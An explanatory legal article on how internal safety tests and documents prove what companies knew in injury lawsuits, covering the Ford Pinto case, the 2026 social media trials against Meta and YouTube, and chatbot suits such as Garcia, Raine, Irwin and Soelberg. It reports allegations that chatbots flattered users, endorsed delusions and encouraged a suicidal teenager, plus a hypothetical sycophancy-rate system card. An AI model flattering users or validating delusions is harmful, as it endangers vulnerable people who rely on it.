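In discovery, each side can demand documents relevant to the dispute, within reason. Even if the family's lawyers don't know the slide exists, they can ask for every test of how the chatbot responds to delusions and question the researchers under oath. The company can withhold confidential legal advice unless the advice furthered a crime or fraud. Courts have considered this exception for lawyers' advice about Meta's research. If the company expects a lawsuit, it has to preserve relevant files, including the slide. If it destroys electronic files to keep them from the other side, a federal judge can tell jurors to presume that the files were unfavorable to the company.

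Judges often let companies hand over files confidentially, so the public may not see them for years. In the California litigation over social media addiction, lawyers first showed several internal documents in open court at a hearing in October 2025, before the first trial. According to Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* (2025), YouTube's documents stated that people who watch videos for a quick mood boost can become addicted, and Meta's stated that beauty filters can worsen body dissatisfaction.

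The rule against hearsay generally stops a party from proving a fact with a statement someone made outside the courtroom. But Federal Rule of Evidence 801 lets a party use its opponent's statements, including what the opponent's employees said about their work while they had the job. The researcher's slide fits that description. California's rule is narrower and generally covers only people with authority to speak for the company, which a junior researcher may lack.

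Even in California, the family can use the slide to show that the executives who received it had been warned. The hearsay rule doesn't apply to that use, because the executives were warned whether or not the 22% figure was right. The family would still need other evidence that the chatbot endorsed delusions, such as the test records or an expert's own test.

These rules favor plaintiffs in one respect. The family can use a worrying study as the company's own statement, but the company can't introduce a reassuring study that way, because the rule covers only statements offered against the party that made them. The company usually has to call the researcher as a witness or show that the study is a routine business record. But if an excerpt would mislead jurors, the company can insist that they see the rest of the document.

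An expert witness can explain what the test measured, including how the researchers chose the conversations and what they counted as an endorsement. Many federal judges don't let experts testify about what the company was thinking. In a 2004 ruling about the diabetes drug Rezulin, for example, a judge in New York excluded expert opinions on a drugmaker's motives and intent because jurors could draw those conclusions themselves.

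Jurors have to infer what the executives knew from ordinary evidence, such as who attended the meeting where the researcher showed the slide, or who replied to the email that included it. The slide proves little about the executives if it sat in a shared folder that none of them opened, but it proves a great deal if one of them wrote "after launch" next to the 22%.

### Fixes made after an injury

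If a company makes its chatbot safer after someone is hurt, Federal Rule of Evidence 407 stops the plaintiff from using the change to prove negligence, a defective design or the need for a warning. One reason for the rule is that companies might otherwise be afraid to fix their products. Another is that a fix is weak evidence, because a careful company may improve a product that was already reasonably safe. The plaintiff can still use the change for other purposes, such as proving that a safer design was feasible if the company denies it.

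The rule may not exclude the evaluation that prompted the fix. It covers measures that would have made the injury less likely, and a test doesn't do that until someone acts on it. In *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopters Textron* (1986), a federal appeals court let jurors hear about stress tests the manufacturer ran after a crash, reasoning that the remedial measures are the steps a company takes to correct the flaws a test reveals. But in *Maddox v. City of Los Angeles* (1986), the Ninth Circuit treated a police department's internal investigation as a remedial measure and excluded it.

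An evaluation that a company runs after an injury can show how the model behaved, but it doesn't show what the company knew when the user got hurt. Rule 407 doesn't exclude an evaluation that the company ran before the injury.

California's version of the rule excludes evidence of later fixes only when it is offered to prove negligence or other culpable conduct. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's supreme court held that the rule doesn't apply to strict liability claims. The plaintiff could therefore tell jurors that the manufacturer had switched to a stronger metal for its gearboxes after his accident. A Californian who sues over a chatbot's defective design could try to use both the evaluation and the fix as evidence.

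### Ford's crash tests

*Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981) remains the standard example of internal tests proving what a company knew. The decision upheld a California civil verdict against Ford over the Pinto, reached two years before an Indiana jury acquitted the company of reckless homicide. In 1972, a new Pinto stalled on a freeway and caught fire when another car hit it from behind at 28 to 37 miles per hour. The driver, Lilly Gray, died, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, suffered severe burns.

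Ford had crash-tested the Pinto's design before selling it. A barrier that hit prototypes from behind at 21 miles per hour drove the fuel tank forward and punctured it. In another test at that speed, a production car's filler pipe tore away and a bolt pierced the tank. Modified prototypes survived the speeds at which the Pinto had failed. There was evidence that a package of improvements costing $15.30 per car would have kept the tank safe in a rear-end collision at 34 to 38 miles per hour.

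The plaintiffs could also show who had seen the results. Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had run its crash tests, testified that senior managers knew about the fuel tank's weakness when they approved the car. One vice president had admitted to Copp that he knew the test results. Another chaired a meeting that considered a report on the tests and postponed the improvements. A 1971 financial review recommended delaying protection for the fuel tanks of all Ford cars to save $20.9 million.

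The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and the appeals court upheld the reduced award. It concluded that Ford had learned from the tests that the design would expose people to serious injury or death in fairly slow collisions, and that the company had weighed lives against profits.

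The most notorious Pinto document played no part in the verdict. It was a Ford analysis that valued each burn death at $200,000 and concluded that a fuel-system improvement cost more than it was worth. *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), by the law professor Gary Schwartz, points out that the trial judge excluded the analysis, that Ford had prepared it for federal regulators, and that it covered rollover fires in all American cars rather than rear-end collisions in Pintos. Reading only that document would give a badly mistaken idea of what Ford had decided about the Pinto, but the evidence the jurors did see was damning.

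Ford's tests also reproduced the kind of collision that burned Grimshaw, which is unusual for internal studies. A study of teenagers' screen habits or a chatbot's flattery is much less closely connected to the harm a plaintiff alleges, and that weaker connection became a major issue in the social media trials of 2026.

### The documents in *K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube*

K.G.M., called Kaley in court, was 20 when her case came to trial in Los Angeles in early 2026. She had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and she said the platforms' design had addicted her and worsened her mental health. Hers was the first of thousands of coordinated cases to reach a jury. The companies behind Snapchat and TikTok settled just before the trial, leaving Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, as defendants.

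Several of the documents her lawyer, Mark Lanier, used were about growth. Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026) describes a 2015 email in which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, set a goal of increasing the time users spent by 12% in 2016. Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026) quotes a 2018 document in which Meta staff wrote that to "win big with teens" the company had to bring them in as tweens, although Instagram's minimum age is 13. YouTube had a "Big Hairy Audacious Goal" of more than a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016. These documents are good evidence that the companies used engagement as a target, but they don't show that anyone expected it to make children ill.

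Meta's research came closer to that. According to the legal news service MLex, Lanier showed jurors internal work in which Meta acknowledged that some adolescents are more likely than others to develop mental health problems from unhealthy social media use. The work listed risks such as poor self-esteem and negative body image, which Kaley had suffered. The law firm Armstrong Teasdale (2026) mentions an internal study called Project Myst, which the plaintiffs used to argue that the companies had concealed known harms. The firm thinks many of the documents put Meta on notice of its platforms' possible effects. Notice of a possible effect requires a careful company to investigate, but it is well short of practical certainty.

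The evidence about beauty filters most clearly links a study to the person in charge. These filters alter a user's photographs, and some mimic plastic surgery. Education Week (2026) reported from the trial that Meta had consulted 18 outside experts, all of whom raised concerns. An employee with two teenage daughters then emailed Zuckerberg about the decision to allow the filters. She wrote that she respected his call but "I don't think it's the right call," according to the television station KQ2.

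Zuckerberg is about as senior as a managing agent can be, and the email made it difficult to argue that the warnings hadn't reached him. But he testified that there wasn't enough evidence that the filters caused harm, and that he sets a high bar for restricting what people can express. Meta had briefly disabled the filters. Fortune (2026) reported that it then decided a complete ban would be "paternalistic" and allowed other people's filters without making or recommending any itself. On this evidence, he knew that experts were worried, but he disagreed with them. The jurors had to decide whether he honestly thought the danger was unproven or was consciously disregarding it.

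### What the Los Angeles jury found

On March 25, 2026, after nine days of deliberation, the jury found against both companies. Reports disagree about what it decided. The litigation website Exlitem wrote that jurors had not found the companies negligent in designing or operating their platforms, only in failing to warn about them. The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) settles the matter, because the jurors answered yes to all seven of its questions about Meta:

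1. Was Meta negligent in the design or operation of Instagram?
2. Was that negligence a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.?
3. Did Meta know, or should it have known, that Instagram was dangerous or likely to be dangerous to minors using it in a foreseeable way?
4. Did it know, or should it have known, that users wouldn't realize this?
5. Did it fail to warn them adequately?
6. Would a reasonable platform company have given a warning or instructions?
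7. Was the failure to do so a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.?

The jurors also answered yes to every question on the Los Angeles Superior Court form for YouTube. So they found negligence in "design or operation," though the form didn't ask them to say which.

Colorado Public Radio's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (2026) reported that the jury determined the companies *knew* their platforms were dangerous or likely to be. The jury's yes to the third question doesn't establish knowledge, because a juror who thought Meta should have noticed the danger but never did would also have answered yes.

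A third verdict form, from the Los Angeles Superior Court, is better evidence that jurors found actual knowledge. The jurors found by clear and convincing evidence that each company had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud." Conscious disregard, the most likely basis for that finding, requires awareness of a probable danger. The form didn't require the jurors to identify which document had convinced them or which executive had been aware of what.

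The Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026) gives the fullest account of the verdict. The jurors split 10–2 on negligent design, foreseeability and harm, and 9–3 on the damages and their division. A California civil verdict requires nine of 12 votes. The jury awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation, making Meta responsible for 70% and YouTube for 30%. After a short further hearing, it deliberated for about 40 minutes and added $3 million in punitive damages, divided in the same proportions.

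| | Meta | YouTube | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |
| Punitive damages | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |
| Total | $4.2 million | $1.8 million | $6 million |

The jurors had heard that Meta's shareholder equity was about $217 billion. The punitive damages against the company came to roughly a thousandth of one percent of that. Two jurors told reporters that Zuckerberg's testimony "didn't sit well with us" because he seemed to change parts of it. His conduct as a witness, along with the documents, may therefore have influenced the result.

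On June 9, 2026, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to set the verdict aside or order a new trial. *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a plaintiff-side press release from the Social Media Victims Law Center, quotes her ruling that substantial evidence showed Meta's "willful and conscious disregard" for the safety of minors and suggested that YouTube had put profits ahead of their safety. She also rejected the companies' Section 230 defense, partly because she had repeatedly told the jurors not to consider content (Insurance Journal, 2026).

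The judge's ruling gives the verdict some support, but it isn't a separate finding that the companies knew. A California judge can throw out a verdict only if no substantial evidence supports it. A judge considering a new trial can weigh the evidence, but can order one for insufficient evidence only if the jury clearly should have reached a different verdict.

Meta filed a notice of appeal on July 7 (So, 2026, *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict*), and YouTube followed less than a week later. The second Los Angeles trial produced no verdict to compare with the first. Meta settled during jury selection (Law360, *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*), and Snap, the only remaining defendant, settled soon afterward.

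### New Mexico's two trials

Kaley had to prove what had happened to one person, while New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta over what it had told people across the state and what it had done to them. The first trial, before a jury, was about deception and ended on March 24, 2026, the day before the Los Angeles verdict. The jury found that Meta had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, for a total of $375 million.

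In a deception case, the state can compare what Meta's researchers had found with what the company was telling the public, without proving that anyone became ill. The judge told jurors to count people under 18 in New Mexico who used the platform because Meta hadn't properly informed them of the risks, or who wouldn't have used it if Meta had. The 75,000 are therefore users who were misled, and they may or may not have been harmed.

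The act covers misleading statements that a company makes "knowingly," but New Mexico's Supreme Court held in 1991 that this includes cases where the speaker should have realized, with reasonable diligence, that the statement was misleading. The penalties also require willful conduct. Even with that requirement, the verdict doesn't mean that Meta was practically certain of harming anyone.

In the second trial, Judge Bryan Biedscheid of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court ruled without a jury. His *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), dated August 6, held that Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right that the general public shares. Meta had compared itself to a factory, arguing that a court could make a factory stop polluting but couldn't close it. The judge accepted the comparison and used it against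 the company, treating Meta's platforms as the factory and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as the pollution.

The judgment cites these internal documents, among others:

| Date | What Meta's staff reported |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Autoplay, endless scroll and low-value notifications were "addictive-like" |
| June 2019 | 26% of the accounts Instagram recommended to groomers belonged to teenagers |
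| May 2020 | Teenagers' brains are about 80% mature, which leaves them vulnerable to novelty and reward |
| August 2022 | 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed signs of problematic use |
| June 2023 | Younger users were the most likely to feel that the app interfered with their lives |

The May 2020 presentation is the most interesting of these for a proxy-optimized product because it recorded both teenagers' vulnerability and the effect of notifications on app use. It summarized nearly 80 of Meta's own product studies and stated that "approval and acceptance are huge rewards for teens." It also contained a diagram showing that fewer notifications lead to fewer sessions and less time spent on the app.

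New Mexico's nuisance statute requires the defendant to have acted knowingly, while the older judge-made version of the claim does not. Biedscheid found Meta liable under both. A heading in the judgment says that Meta "knowingly designed its platforms to maximize engagement," including in ways that harm teenagers. The evidence under that heading strongly supports the claim about engagement and shows that Meta knew addiction and problematic use were a concern. But it doesn't show that executives were practically certain that the features would make a given number of children ill. The evidence also includes an expert's statement that Meta "had knowledge" of the harms, the kind of testimony the judge in the Rezulin case excluded.

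Biedscheid also called anxiety, depression and lost sleep the "highly probable result" of Meta's design. That phrase comes from the test for ordering a defendant to prevent future harm, and that test doesn't depend on what the defendant knew.

The judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment. The state had proposed a 15-year program, which he thought would pay for harms that don't exist yet. The fund and the jury's penalty total $942 million. He also ordered changes to the platforms. Meta said it would appeal, according to PBS. A separate New Mexico ruling in October required Meta to pay $25 billion in a data privacy case, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*.

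A third trial opened in federal court in Oakland on August 18, after dozens of states sued Meta. The exhibits included a 2016 email that called "teen time spent" Instagram's overall goal, according to The Next Web's *'The young ones are the best ones'*. The states also questioned Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, about a feature that nudged teenagers to close the app. They accused him of promoting it publicly even though few teenagers used it, according to WNYC's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*.

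Meta settled the following week. It will pay up to $17 billion over ten years, limit teenagers' time on its platforms, and ban cosmetic-surgery filters for users under 18, according to the California Attorney General's office (*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026). The judge approved the agreement within hours. The Daily Journal noted that Meta denied liability, so the settlement does not establish what it knew. Federal evidence rules also generally stop later plaintiffs from using a settlement to prove the company's liability.

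### The companies' side

A large company produces thousands of studies, emails and slides, and a plaintiff's lawyer shows the jury the worst few dozen. Suppose a company runs 200 studies of features that have no effect on users' well-being, and each study has a 5% chance of finding harm by accident. About ten will report harm. If a lawyer shows jurors only those ten, the company will seem to have ignored repeated warnings. It can present the other 190, but it will need witnesses to explain them, and jurors who have already seen ten alarming slides may have little patience for testimony about statistics.

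This objection is strong against isolated findings, but it doesn't help much against the record of a decision, such as that of the meeting where a Ford vice president put off the fuel tank improvements. Ford's other documents couldn't change what happened at that meeting.

The companies can also object that plaintiffs treat correlations as causes. Meta's 18.3% figure measures how many teenagers had signs of problematic use, but not how many would have had similar trouble with another app. Unhappiness may also lead teenagers to use social media more. At Kaley's trial, the defense pointed to alleged abuse at home, her father's departure when she was three, and medical records in which social media played only a limited part. A Meta spokesperson said that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app."

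New Mexico's main statistical witness, Zachary Ward, tried to address this problem by adjusting the results of a 2023 student survey for the other risk factors it recorded. He concluded that 21% of the state's 11- to 17-year-olds with a mental health concern wouldn't have had one without social media. Three of Meta's experts testified that research doesn't definitively establish that social media causes such harm. Biedscheid found their approach too restrictive and preferred to consider all the evidence together, including long-term studies and experiments in which people gave up social media.

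Ward's figure covers all social media, and a one-year survey can't easily show whether the distress or the heavy use came first. Even if the figure is exactly right, any one of those children would probably have had a mental health concern anyway. The figure can support a claim about a whole state, but Kaley needed evidence from her own life.

Correlations are more useful for proving what a company had reason to suspect. An executive who reads that nearly a fifth of teenage users show signs of problematic use has good reason to order an experiment, even if the study can't identify a cause. A plaintiff can fairly use the study to prove that the company had reason to suspect harm, as long as the jurors don't treat it as proof of what injured her.

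Companies often commission such studies to improve their products, and Meta consulted the 18 experts voluntarily. At Kaley's trial, Meta's lawyer asked jurors to consider whether the company was "on the right path," and Google's lawyer described parental controls and other safety tools, some more than a decade old. A good motive for running a study doesn't change what the company learned from it, but it does make malice harder to prove, especially if the company acted on the results. This defense is much weaker when the company pays for advice and then rejects it, though even then it may have had a sensible reason.

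### A falling sycophancy rate

Suppose a developer releases a chatbot called Model A in January. In March, it tests Model A on 1,000 difficult conversations and finds that 24% of the replies are sycophantic. In June, it releases Model B, whose system card reports that the rate on the same test has fallen from 24% to 9%. Some customers keep using Model A until September. OpenAI's October 2025 figures on users in distress included a similar comparison between models.

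The system card is strong evidence that Model A was sycophantic. The company published it, so even a California court should readily treat it as the company's own statement. The sample is large enough that chance would rarely move the 24% by more than three percentage points. The company would also struggle to argue that the test was meaningless after advertising its improved score.

What the card proves about the company's knowledge depends on when the user was injured.

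| Injury | What the company knew about Model A | How federal Rule 407 would probably apply |
|---|---|---|
| February | Nothing from this test, which it hadn't run | Excludes Model B as proof of a defect, but not the 24% |
| April | That it was sycophantic | Excludes Model B as proof of a defect, but not the 24% |
| July | That it was sycophantic, and that a better model was ready | Doesn't apply, since the test and the fix both came before the injury |

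In the first two cases, the judge might let jurors see the 24% but redact the 9%. If the company then claimed that no one could have made a less sycophantic chatbot at the time, the plaintiff could ask to reveal the 9% to prove that someone could. A system card may also leave out the test date, in which case the plaintiff would need discovery to learn that the test took place in March.

The card doesn't prove that Model A injured anyone. As with OpenAI's tests, the failure rate on difficult conversations doesn't show how often the model fails in ordinary use, and a bad reply doesn't always do harm. A fall of 15 percentage points also doesn't mean that 15% fewer people will get hurt.

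The comparison can still help with part of the proof. Suppose a sycophantic reply from Model A encouraged a user to stop taking medication. If the test rates apply to that conversation, and Model B fails only where Model A did, Model B would have avoided 15 of every 24 such replies, so there is a 62.5% chance that it would have avoided this one. But if there is a 60% chance that the reply caused the injury, the chance that Model B would have prevented the injury is 37.5%, which is too low for the plaintiff to win. An expert could improve on this crude estimate by running the user's messages through both models many times.

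The developer might argue that the card warned users about Model A. The New Mexico judgment suggests this argument could fail. Meta publishes regular reports on how much content breaks its rules, but Biedscheid found that these didn't adequately disclose the risks to young people. They were hard to find, and an expert testified that they measured Meta's success at detecting problems rather than how often users encountered them. A system card that few users read could therefore be good evidence of what a developer knew but a weak warning. The card would still help the developer answer an accusation that it had hidden the problem.

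Suppose two developers test their models before release, and both get a rate of 24%. Each has a fix that takes two weeks and lowers the rate to 9%. The first developer ships the unfixed model because the safer version gets fewer return visits. The second delays its launch and ships the fixed one. In discovery, both would have to hand over the same alarming test result, and a lawyer could show it to a jury in either case.

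The first developer's files would then, much like Ford's, show a failed test, a cheap fix and a decision not to use it. To get punitive damages, a plaintiff would still need evidence that executives understood the danger to people, such as reports of earlier injuries, because the danger of a sycophantic reply is less obvious than that of a burning car. The second developer's users never encountered the model that failed a quarter of the time. That developer does know about the remaining 9% failure rate, and it could be negligent if another easy fix was available. But its test result would help show that it looked for the problem and spent two weeks reducing it.

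The developer that tested Model A in March did something in between, because it kept offering a model it knew was sycophantic until it had a replacement. If its engineers needed those three months to build Model B, the delay may have been reasonable, especially if the company protected its most vulnerable users in the meantime. If Model B was ready in April and the company held it back for a launch event in June, the user injured that April has a much better case.

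## What have courts decided so far about chatbot makers?

The Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, but no court appears to have found the same of a chatbot maker. Most rulings on injuries linked to chatbots have come early in a case, often when the company asks the judge to dismiss it. The judge then assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim. If the judge lets the case continue, the plaintiff hasn't yet proved any of those facts but can look for proof in the company's files.

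### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Character.AI is an app where users talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with the app's chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which runs the app, along with its founders and Google, their former employer. On May 21, 2025, federal judge Anne Conway in Orlando let the wrongful death suit proceed, according to The Star's *In lawsuit over teen's death, US judge rejects arguments* (2025).

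Conway treated Character.AI as a product for some purposes. Garcia could bring product liability claims over defects in the app, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not over the ideas expressed in a conversation. A claim about training on a proxy would be harder to classify, because training a chatbot to prolong conversations is a design decision but affects users only through what the chatbot writes.

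Conway's ruling on speech was less final than the title of Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) suggests. A report on the First Amendment website of MTSU, a university in Tennessee, quotes her as "not prepared" to hold that the chatbots' output is speech "at this stage." According to Futurism, she thought the companies had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) are speech. But she also held that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive those words, so the company could have raised the First Amendment again later.

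Most of Garcia's claims didn't depend on what the companies knew, but her claim that Google had aided Character Technologies required actual knowledge. She alleged that Google knew about the technology's risks because the founders had worked on AI there before starting their own company. Conway let that claim continue and dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, which requires deliberate or reckless conduct. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that Garcia hadn't properly alleged conduct that was outrageous enough, a separate requirement from the companies' state of mind.

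The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle, on confidential terms, so no jury heard the evidence. Other courts can find Conway's reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to follow it. Soon after the ruling, the law professor Eric Goldman warned that early wins like Garcia's might give plaintiffs false hope. He also wrote in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that such suits might overrun the AI industry.

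### A defamation ruling on what OpenAI knew

In a Georgia defamation case, the court examined evidence of what a chatbot maker knew. In 2023, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and it produced a false account in which the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money from a gun-rights group. Walters sued OpenAI. To recover damages as a public figure, he had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

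Walters pointed out that OpenAI knew ChatGPT sometimes invents things. In May 2025, the judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She held that this general awareness wasn't enough when nobody at the company had known about the answer in question. She also found no negligence, partly because OpenAI had worked to reduce such errors and had warned users about them. The journalist who received the answer hadn't believed it.

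OpenAI could cite this ruling against a plaintiff who argues that it must have known about a harmful conversation because it knew its model was sycophantic. The comparison is limited, because a defamation claim depends on what the defendant thought about a particular statement, whereas a plaintiff seeking punitive damages for an injury can rely on the defendant's awareness of a danger to users in general.

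### What Adam Raine's parents allege

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman on August 26, 2025, four months after their son's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) called it the first suit of its kind against the company. The original complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI*, includes claims for defective design and failure to warn, each brought under both strict liability and negligence. The parents can win on these claims without proving that anyone at OpenAI knew of the danger. They also want punitive damages, which require proof of at least conscious disregard. Three sets of allegations bear on whether OpenAI's conduct met that standard.

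**Safety testing.** The parents allege that OpenAI moved GPT-4o's launch up to May 13, 2024, a day before Google was due to present new AI products, and compressed months of planned safety testing into one week. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2025) that the trial would be about whether OpenAI and Altman had rushed out a dangerous model "to try to win the AI race."

The complaint's account of a short schedule has some support from The Washington Post, which reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed tests of GPT-4o into a week, though the company denied cutting corners. But those tests concerned catastrophic risks, such as whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Rushing them may have been careless, but it doesn't show that anyone thought the model was dangerous to a suicidal teenager. The parents would have a much stronger case if they found a message in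 which someone asked for more time to test long conversations with vulnerable users.

In an amended complaint in October 2025, the parents alleged that OpenAI had twice weakened its written rules for how the model handles self-harm. In 2022, the rules required the model to refuse to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, shortly before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI allegedly instructed the model to offer support and crisis resources and not to "change or quit the conversation." In February 2025, the company allegedly moved self-harm from its list of prohibited content to a section on taking care in risky situations. The parents say Adam's use then rose from a few dozen messages a day to about 300.

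These rules are good evidence that OpenAI expected some users to be suicidal and chose how the chatbot should respond. The family's lawyers say the changes make this a case about intentional misconduct rather than reckless indifference. OpenAI wrote the rules intentionally, but that doesn't mean it intended or expected anyone to die. There is also a respectable reason to continue the conversation, since a person in crisis may feel abandoned if the chatbot refuses to talk. The important question is why OpenAI made the change. An email showing that it wanted to keep these users on the app longer would be far more damaging than evidence that it was following a psychiatrist's advice.

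The parents allege that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time before the launch. If they can prove this, they should have little trouble meeting California's requirement that an officer or managing agent be responsible for the misconduct. They would still need to show what the staff told him, because he would have known less about the danger if the staff made a vague request for more testing than if he read a warning that the model encourages suicidal users.

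### How OpenAI answers

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and argues that the full chats support this (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). According to OpenAI, Adam told ChatGPT that he had shown several significant risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for years before he used it. If jurors think he would probably have died even without ChatGPT, his parents will lose their main claims for lack of causation, even if OpenAI knew a great deal about the danger.

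The company also points to more than 100 occasions when ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help. That is some evidence against conscious disregard, because OpenAI had built a safeguard that operated. But a safeguard that repeats the same advice 100 times to someone whose condition is getting worse may not be working well. The parents can argue that the repeated referrals, like the 377 flagged messages, gave OpenAI reason to try something else.

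OpenAI's third argument is that Adam broke its terms of use, which prohibit anyone under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and prohibit all users from bypassing its safeguards or using it for suicide or self-harm. A manufacturer can sometimes escape liability when someone misuses its product in a way it couldn't foresee. But OpenAI can hardly argue that it didn't foresee a use that its own terms prohibit. The ban helps OpenAI more if it can show that Adam deliberately evaded the safeguards, since that affects how much of the responsibility is his.

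### The coordinated cases in San Francisco

On February 3, 2026, a judge ordered that a group of suits against OpenAI from different California counties be handled together. The order, San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), created Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, recommended San Francisco as the location, and paused the cases until a trial judge took over. Coordination saves the parties from arguing the same preliminary questions in several courts, but it doesn't decide whether any claims are valid.

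The proceeding began with 12 cases, including *Raine*. At a hearing on July 24, lawyers told Judge Ethan Schulman that about two dozen suits could soon become 50 or more. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the litigation could last for years. In August, Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs, who are also suing Microsoft, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By December 1, the proceeding had grown to 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

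The parties were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service, which would rule out the strict liability claims. The families reply that putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety is a design defect. None of the coordinated cases appears to have reached trial.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarizes eight of the original cases, based on the plaintiffs' motion. Five concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Four rely partly on California's law against assisting suicide, and one of those four also relies on manslaughter. The plaintiffs cite these criminal laws in civil suits under negligence per se, a rule that breaking a safety law can itself establish carelessness.

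Arguing that OpenAI broke the law on assisting suicide may make the plaintiffs' case harder to prove, because they would have to show that the company acted deliberately. An ordinary negligence claim doesn't require this, and they can still rely on one if the first argument fails.

The date of each injury will affect what OpenAI can plausibly say it didn't know. Jacob Irwin came to believe he had discovered a way to travel faster than light, and he spent 63 days in psychiatric hospitals between May and August 2025. Tech Justice Law's *Irwin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, a page by one of the groups representing him, blames GPT-4o's flattery and says OpenAI skipped meaningful safety testing. By May, OpenAI had publicly admitted that its April update was sycophantic. If the conversations that harmed Irwin came after that admission, he can use it to prove what the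 company knew about the model's behavior, but not to prove that it expected anyone to be hospitalized.

A more recent suit concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and romanticized the deaths of ancient Stoics. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that the words "eudaimonia," a Greek term for living well, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. That count alone is weak evidence, since both words are normal in discussions of ancient philosophy.

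The date of Mathias's death is more important because it came almost eight months after the Raines sued and six months after OpenAI published its estimates of how many users showed signs of suicidal planning. By then, the company couldn't claim it had never considered the risk. But it had also added parental controls and retrained its model, so it has better evidence that it wasn't ignoring the danger.

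### Rulings in the Soelberg and Doe cases

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut. Her estate sued OpenAI in state court in San Francisco, and his sued in federal court there. His estate alleges that for months ChatGPT confirmed his paranoid belief that his mother was spying on him. It also alleges that OpenAI knew of the risks to mentally ill users and "rushed through or ignored" its safety procedures before releasing GPT-4o. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause his estate's case because it overlapped with the state case.

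Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026. He found "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve the federal one, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. He did not decide whether the estate had a valid claim against OpenAI.

One of his reasons is still relevant to what a developer knows. He noted that a claim for failure to warn depends on the defendant's "knowledge, actual or constructive," of the risk, and that the risk of Soelberg hurting himself may differ from the risk of him hurting his mother. A developer could have plenty of evidence that its chatbot worsens suicidal thoughts but little that it leads people to attack their relatives. OpenAI's published estimates cover psychosis and suicidal planning but not violence toward others. The mother's estate may therefore need different documents than the son's estate to show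 what OpenAI knew, even though both deaths followed the same conversations.

A woman suing OpenAI as Jane Doe over her ex-boyfriend's alleged stalking won a temporary order in April 2026. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that OpenAI had to keep the man's account locked and give her lawyers his chat logs by April 17. The order protected her while the case continued but did not decide whether OpenAI had done anything wrong.

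Doe's first claim in Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) is negligent entrustment, a claim more often brought against someone who lent a car to a dangerous driver. She has to show that OpenAI knew, or had reason to know, that the man was likely to use ChatGPT to hurt someone. OpenAI said it suspended his account on April 8, when it was first informed of the situation. That is hard to reconcile with the warning Doe says she sent in November and the reply she says she received, so a court may have to decide which account is right.

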